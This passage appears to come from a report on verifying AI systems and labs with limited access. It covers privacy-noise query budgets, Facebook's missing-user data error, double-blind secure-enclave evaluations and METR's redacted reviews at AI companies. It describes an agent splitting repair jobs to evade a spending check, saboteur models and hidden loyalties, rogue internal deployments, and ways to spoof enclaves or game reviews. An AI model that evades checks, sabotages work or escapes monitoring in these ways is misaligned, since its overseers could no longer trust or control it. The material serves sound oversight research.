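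Suppose the true number of flagged runs is 40, and the association allows a total budget of 1 for the whole review.

| | Small budget per query: ε = 0.1 | Large budget per query: ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale, b | 10 | 1 |
| Range that holds 95% of answers | 10 to 70 | 37 to 43 |
| How far one answer can raise a 50% suspicion that a particular run is among those flagged | To 52% | To 73% |
| Queries before the budget runs out | 10 | 1 |

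A reviewer who spends 0.1 and gets the answer 52 can say only that the true figure is probably between 22 and 82. Spending the whole budget on one question gives a figure accurate enough to publish but leaves nothing for a follow-up.

Total ε is limited because a reviewer could otherwise average out the noise by repeating a question. At ε = 0.1, a single answer is typically off by about 14, but the average of a thousand answers would typically be off by less than 0.5, which nearly reveals the true count. The software therefore adds up the ε of every answer and refuses any query that would take the sum over the limit. Some groups of questions use less of the limit than the sum of their ε values. For example, separate counts for each week of April, at ε = 0.1 each, use only 0.1 in total because each run falls in a single week.

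Once the budget is gone, the reviewers can keep analysing the answers they have, but the server accepts no more queries about those records. Waiting does not restore the budget, because the reviewers still have the earlier answers. The association can raise the limit, which weakens its promise to tenants, or the reviewers can move on to May's records. The reviewers therefore have to plan the order of their queries carefully, and misleading mock data can lead them to use part of the budget finding out how the real table differs. *Lomas* (2024) describes a query platform that helps with planning by estimating how much of the budget a query will use before the user runs it. LinkedIn's data managers gave each query its own budget, which limits the combined disclosure only if someone also caps the number of queries.

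Differential privacy protects individuals in large groups by limiting how much any one record can affect a query's result, which also makes it bad at finding rare events. If the agent did something dangerous in one of the 6,200 runs, even a query with ε = 1 could not reliably distinguish that one case from none. To find such misconduct, a reviewer needs to read individual records, as Samuel Bowman did to find Anthropic's saboteur models, or at least needs the company to agree to show them the runs that a query picks out.

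The noise also does little to protect trade secrets. At ε = 1, a competitor who saw the result would know almost exactly how often the association's agent broke its own rules. An owner that wants to keep such facts secret still has to review the questions, which brings back the risk that it will refuse the awkward ones.

### Facebook's missing users

People who never see the records have trouble telling whether any are missing. Facebook's work with Social Science One, a research consortium, shows that missing records can go unnoticed for years even when researchers work with the data itself. Facebook supplied a table of ten trillion cells covering every web address that users had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017. The table recorded views, clicks, shares and reactions, broken down by country, age, gender and political identity.

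On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced a major error in the US figures. It had accidentally left out everyone without a detectable political leaning, roughly half of its US users. The Independent reported that researchers had been using the table for two years without knowing this. Facebook told them that data on other countries did not appear to be inaccurate, according to the New York Times report excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

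An outside researcher, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, found the error when he noticed that the table did not match Facebook's public "Widely Viewed Content Report"; Facebook's own checks had not found it (Tech Newsday, *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data*, 2021). Another researcher, Cody Buntain, said that he and his colleagues "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data" (quoted in Werdmuller, *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*, 2021).

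The missing users had a modest effect on at least one study. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis with the corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The paper had found that the table exaggerated the share of clicks that went to fake news, because it left out web addresses with fewer than 100 public shares. In the rerun, the table's share fell from 10% to 7%, compared with 2.5% in a representative sample, so the exaggeration was about threefold instead of fourfold and the main conclusion stood. On this measure, the missing users had made Facebook look worse than it was, which fits an accident better than an attempt to flatter the company.

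Remote queries alone would not have prevented the error. PySyft would have run the researchers' code correctly on the table Facebook loaded, but half the users were missing from that table, so the code would have returned an accurate answer about the wrong group of people. A mock table with the same columns would not have revealed the omission. Privacy noise would not have hidden the omission, since the noise is tiny compared with the activity of half a country's users.

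A researcher could still have exposed the gap with a query, by asking for the total views of some popular pages and comparing the answer with Facebook's public report, much as Giglietto did. That would have required someone to suspect a problem, Facebook to approve the query and an outside figure to exist. Researchers with direct access to the table also needed an outside figure, and they took two years to find the gap, so the episode is not a strong argument for handing over records instead of accepting queries. Direct access does have one advantage, because someone browsing the rows may notice an oddity they would never have thought to ask about.

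Defenders of remote queries accept that the basic version depends on trust. OpenMined says the simplest of the five setups proposed in its tutorial requires the auditor to trust that the records are genuine. It says the more advanced setups add checks until the records become very difficult to fake, swap or tamper with. Beers and Toner expect future versions to stop owners from deleting logs or substituting a different model. EleutherAI lists evaluators' doubts about the honesty of results among the problems still to solve.

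In the setup used by Trask and colleagues, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, known in computing as attestation. A reviewer can use this record to confirm that only the approved code produced the result. This guards against an owner inventing an answer, but it would not have helped with Facebook's error, because the signature is still valid when the right code runs on half the data.

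To show that nothing is missing, the owner has to commit to the records before anyone asks about them. The repairs agent's software could number each run as it happens and send a hash of it to an outside party the same day, so that a later deletion would leave a visible gap. A hash made on the first day of the review cannot reveal what was deleted in April. Even daily hashes miss any run that the software failed to log, so reviewers also need a source that the association does not control, such as the engineers' invoices. If the invoices include repairs that appear in none of the 6,200 runs, either the log is incomplete or someone booked those repairs another way.

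## Testing a model inside a secure enclave

With remote queries, the company that owns the records reads the reviewer's code and usually sees the answer first. A secure enclave can remove much of that advantage. It is a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the people running the computer cannot read it. If a company loads a model into an enclave and an evaluator loads test questions, the evaluator can learn how the model answers without seeing its weights, and the company never sees the questions. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation.

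### How a sealed test runs

Suppose an auditor has written 300 messages from invented tenants that tempt the repairs agent's model to split jobs. The auditor wants to keep the messages secret, and the firm that supplies the model wants to keep its weights secret. The test would go as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of its software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program. Engineers call the resulting hashes a measurement.
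2. The processor signs the measurement with a private key, which it derives from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
3. The firm and the auditor each compare the measurement with the one they expect from the software they agreed on. Each also sends the enclave a new random number to include in the signed report, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
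4. If everything matches, each side sends its files through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, or releases the key to files that it uploaded earlier in encrypted form.
5. The test program gives the model the 300 messages and counts the split jobs.
6. The enclave releases only the output that both sides approved, and only to the people they chose.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys the temporary key that encrypted its memory, which makes anything left there unreadable.

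The signed report is an attestation in the computing sense. In an access agreement, "attestation" means a company's formal statement that a fact is true, and no hardware verifies that statement.

A hash is of little use to someone who cannot tell which program it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone can turn the public source code into an identical program with an identical hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substituted program. The check must also have a consequence, because, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* warns, attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only files the reports and nobody reads them. In a sealed test, if the check fails, nobody sends the weights or the questions to the enclave.

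Both sides have to approve the code, but the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this with a list of permitted operations. The firm can hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send data out of the enclave. The auditor can hide parts of the scoring method in the same way. This could also help with remote queries, where the owner can often guess from the code what a reviewer suspects.

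### Limits that the machine enforces

The two-week review of the repairs agent relied heavily on promises, because the server could not stop a reviewer from photographing the screen. In an enclave, the approved program sets the scope of access. There is no screen, keyboard or remote login, so nobody can open extra files. Access ends when the job does, and the auditor then has only the agreed result to delete. If that result is a whole number from 0 to 300, it can carry at most about 8 bits of information (log₂ 301 ≈ 8.2), far too little to reveal the model's weights.

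The machine applies the approved rules even if one side misread them, so if the program returns the model's full replies, the auditor can keep all 300 indefinitely. Whoever launches the enclave also has the special power to switch it off. If the firm is the host, it can stop the test halfway, but it would have to decide before seeing any result. A contract would have to say whether the firm may do this and who pays for a second attempt.

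### Why evaluators have secrets too

A safety test loses value once the developer has the questions. If a model fails a share f of unseen questions, and has learned safe replies to a share c of the test, the failure rate that an evaluator measures is

(1 − c) × f.

If half of a test's questions have leaked, a model that fails 20% of unseen questions will fail only 10% of the test, though it is no safer with real users. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam paper.

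A company can promise not to log the questions an evaluator sends through its API, but the evaluator cannot check whether it keeps that promise. It is unclear how often such questions end up in training data. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. But Xu and colleagues studied public mathematics tests, which developers can pick up from the web, so their findings are weak evidence about private questions sent under contract. Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, write that contracts and no-logging rules "have long kept external test prompts confidential". A company in Google's position would be likely to say this, and outsiders cannot easily confirm or refute it. An enclave would reduce the need to trust the company.

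Keeping the questions private also lets an evaluator reuse them on next year's model and compare the scores. Disclosing questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous, or reveal what a government is worried about.

This secrecy disadvantages the developer. A firm that learns only that its model split 21 of 300 jobs cannot check whether the auditor scored the replies fairly, and it has little information to help it fix the fault. The auditor could give the firm a few of the failed messages and retire them from the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, divides its questions in advance. According to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, its safety test uses public prompts for transparency and private ones for official results.

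### The 2024 trial

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests, so neither organisation put a real secret at risk.

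Each organisation kept its files on its own server, with a mock version that a researcher could use to write code. The enclave was on a third machine, rented from Microsoft's cloud service, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the signatures. Both organisations approved the code through PySyft, and the enclave then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

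Drawing up, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 71 seconds, so people's work took up about 96% of the time. The total excludes setting up the servers, and a script that touches only public files is easier to approve than one that touches a company's most valuable property. The participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

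The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture. That did not matter because GPT-2 was public, but a company would object if its model were secret. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave, but not whether either would trust the enclave with something it needed to protect.

### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google took that step in a pilot it announced on 27 August 2026. AVERI and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety test. These prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful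 in Singapore. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and a single H100.

The design's seven steps largely follow the sequence above. Either the model's owner or the evaluator can launch the enclave and pay for it. If the two parties' code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test before uploading the real files.

In the technical report's overview of the method, only aggregate scores leave the enclave. In AVERI's test, the enclave also released the model's replies in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. Reading the replies can reveal problems that an average hides, as Samuel Bowman found with Anthropic's saboteur models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies.

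The published accounts contain much more about the method than about Gemini. Neither the technical report nor Google's announcement gives the number of prompts, the scores or the staff hours. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance on the Canadian government's website, says that evaluators should provide enough information for others to understand and trust a result. By that standard, the public can learn almost nothing from the pilot about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. The evaluators could have published a failure rate for each type of hazard without revealing any prompts.

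How much computing and time such a test takes is also uncertain. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it on Gemini. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, which fits the 2024 timings, but they do not say how long either took.

Google risked less with this model than it would have with its newest one. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. The model also ran on one graphics chip. The largest models need many, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues plan to work on larger clusters next.

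### What AVERI had to take on trust

An ordinary API would also have kept Gemini's weights secret from AVERI. The enclave added protection for the prompts, but the case for that protection had gaps. Trask and colleagues say that data in an enclave stays secret unless the cloud operator and the chip maker collude, and in this test the company that ran the cloud also owned the model.

| What AVERI relied on | What could go wrong | What reduced the risk |
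|---|---|---|
| Intel's and Nvidia's chips | Someone exploits a flaw or a stolen key to sign a false measurement | Every customer gets the same low-level chip software, so an operator cannot change it to target one of them |
| Google's data centre | Someone with physical access tampers with the machine | Encrypted memory, though a physical attack may defeat it |
| Google's model software | Code that AVERI could not inspect copies the prompts out | The model server used a local connection inside the machine to receive prompts |
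| Google's operating system for the enclave | Google builds a version that differs from the public source code | Outsiders have validated the build process, but cannot reproduce the individual builds |
| Google's attestation service | It approves software that it should have rejected | Google publishes the expected measurements for the operating system |

The uninspected software is probably the most important of these gaps, because the list of permitted operations was supposed to let each side hide its code safely. Gemini's software relied on proprietary components that are not in any open-source library, and rewriting them would have been too much work for the pilot. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. The model server did not need a network to receive prompts because the connection was local, but this does not prove that the software could not send them elsewhere.

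Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to extract its chip's signing key and use it to make an ordinary computer look like an enclave. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* describes TEE.Fail, a 2025 attack that extracted such keys with a $1,000 device attached to the memory connection. It worked on the Intel and AMD technologies that the 2026 and 2024 tests used. The need for physical access rules out most outsiders but not a cloud operator, though there is no sign that Google did this.

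Even genuine, approved code can be faulty. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation cannot guarantee that code is free of weaknesses or backdoors. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding 28 issues in a system that Meta had built from AMD and Nvidia enclaves to process WhatsApp messages. Eight were severe enough that an attacker could have used them to get round the privacy protections. Meta's enclaves could still have produced valid signatures for that software.

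Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain an advanced model, because if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. This may not work, because by their account the chip measures software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. Something would have to keep measuring the software during the test, where the model could not interfere.

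The pilot therefore protected AVERI better against accidents than against a determined attempt by Google to see its prompts. With an API, one careless logging setting could expose the prompts. In the enclave, a leak would have required uninspected code that could send data out, a false attestation or a physical attack. Renting the machine from another company, as in the 2024 trial, would give Google less control, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

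### Matching the tested model to the public one

The measurement covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded later as one of the owner's private files. An evaluator can therefore know which program ran without knowing whether the company supplied the model that its customers use. Companies have a motive to supply whichever model scores best. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the best score.

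The technical report on the Gemini test does not describe any check that the weights in the enclave are the ones Google's public service uses. The company could publish a hash of the weights it serves, and the enclave could hash the file it receives and include that hash in the signed result. A mismatch would show that the company had supplied different weights for the test, but the company could still publish the hash of one model and serve another. An evaluator could look for this by putting the same questions to both models and comparing the replies. But ordinary questions might not distinguish two models that differ only in how they handle dangerous requests, and sending the secret test questions to the public service would reveal them to the company.

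The public service could also run in an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that does this. A public policy lists the approved versions of the model, its software and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), so customers can check what is answering them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording a data centre's network traffic instead. The operator would commit to the records in advance, and inspectors would check a random sample in an isolated environment.

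Sampling works well against frequent substitution but often misses rare substitution. If an operator used a different model for 1% of requests, and checking a request always revealed the switch, a sample of 300 requests would miss the substitution about 5% of the time. At 0.1%, the same sample would miss it 74% of the time.

Two products may differ even if their models have identical weights. For its benchmark, MLCommons treats any change that affects the end-to-end workflow as creating a different system. Testing only the repairs agent's model would leave out the agent's instructions, booking software and spending check. The auditor would need to load copies of these into the enclave, or at least simulate them, before using the 300 messages to test whether the agent splits jobs.

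### Reasoning, training and past conduct

The published accounts of the Gemini test mention prompts and replies, but not the chain of thought or activations. Approved code in an enclave could also return the raw reasoning, or run a probe on the activations and release only the scores, which would give an evaluator some of the benefits of white-box access while keeping the weights hidden. Neither trial attempted this. The evaluator would need to know enough about the model's architecture to write the probe, and Trask and colleagues leave masking that architecture to future work.

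Keeping the questions secret stops a model from repeating memorised answers, but the developer may have trained it on similar questions, such as AILuminate's public prompts. A good score could then partly reflect practice at this style of test. In notes on an early version, MLCommons cautioned that a good result means only that the test found no critical weakness, and that experts, not real users, wrote the prompts. A model that can recognise a test may also recognise these prompts, even if its developer has not seen them. The test also does not examine the training data, so it would miss planted examples like those that exposed a hidden loyalty in the auditing experiments.

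A sealed test also cannot show how the agent behaved in the past. If the model splits none of the 300 invented jobs, the agent may still have split dozens of real ones in April, perhaps under an older version of its instructions. To check, the housing association could load its 6,200 transcripts into the enclave in place of the model, and the reviewers could run a partly hidden query on them. The association would learn less about what the reviewers suspected and could not alter the answer, but it could still withhold some transcripts from the enclave. The reviewers would also still have to read some transcripts to find unexpected kinds of evasion, and the enclave would no longer protect the transcripts taken out for them to read.

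## METR's reviews of confidential evidence at AI companies

A sealed test suits questions that both sides can turn into a program beforehand. Other questions, such as how fast a company's models are improving or whether its own agents could escape its control, require a reviewer to read internal figures, question staff and follow up on odd answers. The reviewer learns a good deal that the public does not know, and the company's terms determine how much of it the reviewer can publish. METR carried out several such reviews in 2025 and 2026, on terms that differed widely.

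### Four companies in one report

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which of its non-public evidence could appear in METR's public Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, but none had editorial control over the public report.

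METR judged it plausible that the companies' internal AI agents were both able and motivated to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate autonomously without any human's knowledge. To reach this view, METR studied the models' capabilities, their alignment and how the companies monitored them, drawing partly on non-public information such as how the companies used the models internally (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

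Readers can check little of this. Anyone can test a public model's capabilities, but the conclusion concerns internal models. Outsiders cannot run those models, read their raw reasoning or inspect the monitoring around them. The summary also refers to AI companies in general, so readers cannot tell from it whether the finding applied equally to all four.

Under the same rule, the housing association could stop its reviewers from mentioning that the spending check looks at one booking at a time, but not from concluding that the £200 limit does not work. Tenants would learn that there was a problem but not what caused it. That is much better than learning nothing, but they would be unable to judge whether a later repair had fixed it.

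Later assessments also rely on conclusions of this kind. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it used the Frontier Risk Report for background on trends and on earlier models. Someone tracing that assessment back to its evidence would therefore reach records that only METR and the companies have seen.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large review covered only Anthropic and had a narrower focus. METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing the research. The review ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power,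 staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own list of the evidence, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

While this work was under way, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR could test models itself in the four-company review, but here it relied on Anthropic's records and staff accounts, so an error in the company's own benchmark scores could have carried over into the findings.

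METR disclosed that Anthropic also narrowed the scope partway through. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have been suppressing a METR finding, although it would have known roughly what the figures looked like.

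Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They based this partly on confidential evidence. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had been rising by 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that it now rises by 19.

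| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers doubt about each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The 1.1 to 2.9 range comes from changing assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models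 are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If that guess is right, a doubled rate would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. But the guess is much less certain than the measurement. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for a training run to finish.

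The estimate lost some of these qualifications as it spread. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, says in its summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's figure covers clearly specified tasks, and METR considers their link to wider real-world ability uncertain.

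### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment opens by saying that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. The redactions included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power through better methods), and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research.

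Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. This is a believable reason for withholding a description of a method that works, and there is also a safety argument for doing so, since faster AI development leaves everyone less time for precautions. It is a weaker reason for withholding a bare percentage. Readers see only the categories of what was removed, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic removed more than its reason required. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

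Comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives a rare view of what a company may leave out. The public version described AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research as large but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

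The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. The correction came in November, about three months after the report.

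### Checking a company's own argument

The August report was one of several in which Anthropic argued that the risk from its models was low and asked METR to look for weaknesses. Such a review takes fewer resources than an independent investigation, but the company chooses the argument and most of the evidence.

METR's first such review was its 2025 assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage work. The review relied mainly on written answers and interviews. One set of follow-up questions led Anthropic to discover that its staff had misunderstood one another about how its training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor reliably. A one-time checklist would probably have missed this misunderstanding, which mattered because anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning needs to know whether training has shaped it.

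METR also had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were given in good faith, and said that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Questioning can expose mistakes like the miscommunication when people's answers conflict, but colleagues who have agreed on a false answer can keep it consistent. To catch them, reviewers would need evidence that those colleagues do not control, such as original logs or the results of a test the reviewers run themselves.

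By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, METR had a settled way of judging redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies four tests to the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version:

1. What kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
2. Does METR agree with the reason that the company gave in public?
3. Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness?
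4. Does any of the missing material bear on METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had labelled four of the passages as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety passage also concerned the company's operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the five in full would do Anthropic some harm without helping the public understand the risk much better, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

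These tests covered only the five passages. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not consider whether each of those answers should have been public. Some of the answers changed the review. METR had objected that the report did not adequately explain whether the tasks used in training rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic replied with more results from its automated scan of those tasks, and METR downgraded the objection from significant to minor. METR also learned from this correspondence that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff then gave a basic check by hand.

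In another case, METR withdrew an objection completely. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR wanted to know why before counting this as good news. Anthropic privately explained the cause, and according to the published review, the explanation satisfied METR. Readers cannot judge whether it should have. However, METR marks where private explanations resolved its objections, so a sceptical reader can check whether the overall conclusion would hold if an objection still stood. In this case it would, because METR had rated the objection as minor.

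In its private answers, Anthropic also told METR that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report implied. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

In May 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not find that Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic's argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests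 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field, so knowing only that METR agreed would give readers too high an opinion of Anthropic's reasoning.

### Weighing a verdict without its evidence

Readers can use a statement about redactions to judge how much of the conclusion the visible evidence can support. In the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, that evidence supported most of the conclusion, so readers can follow the published argument and accept or reject it. In the acceleration assessment, it supported much less. Without the statement, readers might have mistaken the published charts for METR's whole case and dismissed the conclusion because the charts are consistent with any value from 1.1 to 2.9.

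It is unclear from the statement whether the missing evidence would strengthen or weaken the public argument. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it has a stronger case than the one it is allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Some of that evidence may have made the team less confident. Mowshowitz has better grounds for regretting the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks, because a forecast that research will keep speeding up depends heavily on what might slow it down.

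A reviewer's statement that raises no concerns about redactions can also be misleading. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report contained no specific redactions, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey. If a company never writes evidence into its report, there is no redaction for a reviewer to comment on. A useful statement therefore has to cover everything the reviewer relied on, including private correspondence, and list what the reviewer asked for and did not get.

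The terms of three reviews from autumn 2026 suggest that the amount of redaction is a poor guide to how open a company has been.

| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten working days of access to the model with visible reasoning | Could review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final wording |
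| Review of the section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could cut any part or veto publication | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had more power over that text than over the November one but removed nothing, probably in part because the reviewers had read only one document and so had less confidential information to reveal. The public still learned more about Anthropic from the heavily redacted assessment than it could have learned from the unredacted October review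 on the same question.

A veto does harm mainly when outsiders don't know that a review took place. Suppose a reviewer clears 80% of safe companies and mistakenly clears 20% of unsafe ones. If a reader initially thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, one favourable review should raise their confidence that it is safe from 50% to 80%. But suppose the company secretly commissions three independent reviews and publishes one favourable result if it gets any. A safe company would have one to publish 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³), and an unsafe company 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so the published result should raise the reader's confidence only to 67%. There is no sign that Anthropic did this with METR, but announcing each review when it begins would rule it out with little effort.

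Readers also have to consider what the reviewer stands to gain or lose. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. These pressures remain after METR discloses them, but readers can then look for their effects, for example in how hard METR argued over particular cuts.

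Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposed a standard for such work six weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that outside scientists must trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on difficult scientific questions instead of having to trust the evaluators' judgment. Publication would also let rival companies learn from one another's safety work and let the public see which evaluators are competent. Cotra thought METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this standard. The acceleration assessment fell well short of it, because the disputed step was the kind of judgment she argued outsiders should not have to take on trust.

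Readers can reasonably treat the published part of METR's assessment as evidence and the rest as the opinion of a well-informed group. The published analysis gives fair support to the claim that progress at Anthropic sped up, but weak support to any particular figure for the speedup. The narrower claims, that the rate of progress about doubled and that AI caused most of the increase, depend on METR's reading of records that few others have seen. McCandlish's statement that many of METR's conclusions matched his own adds little, since both looked at the same company's data.

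Another evaluator could test METR's judgment without further publication. Anthropic says it also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It could show a second team the redacted evidence and have that team make its own estimate before seeing METR's. Agreement would be some evidence for METR's estimate, and disagreement would show how much the estimate depended on interpretation. Mowshowitz instead wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

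### The reviewer as a security risk

Each review leaves METR with non-public information about the company. METR holds such information from several competing companies, and later worked inside OpenAI too, so a single break-in at METR could expose more than one developer.

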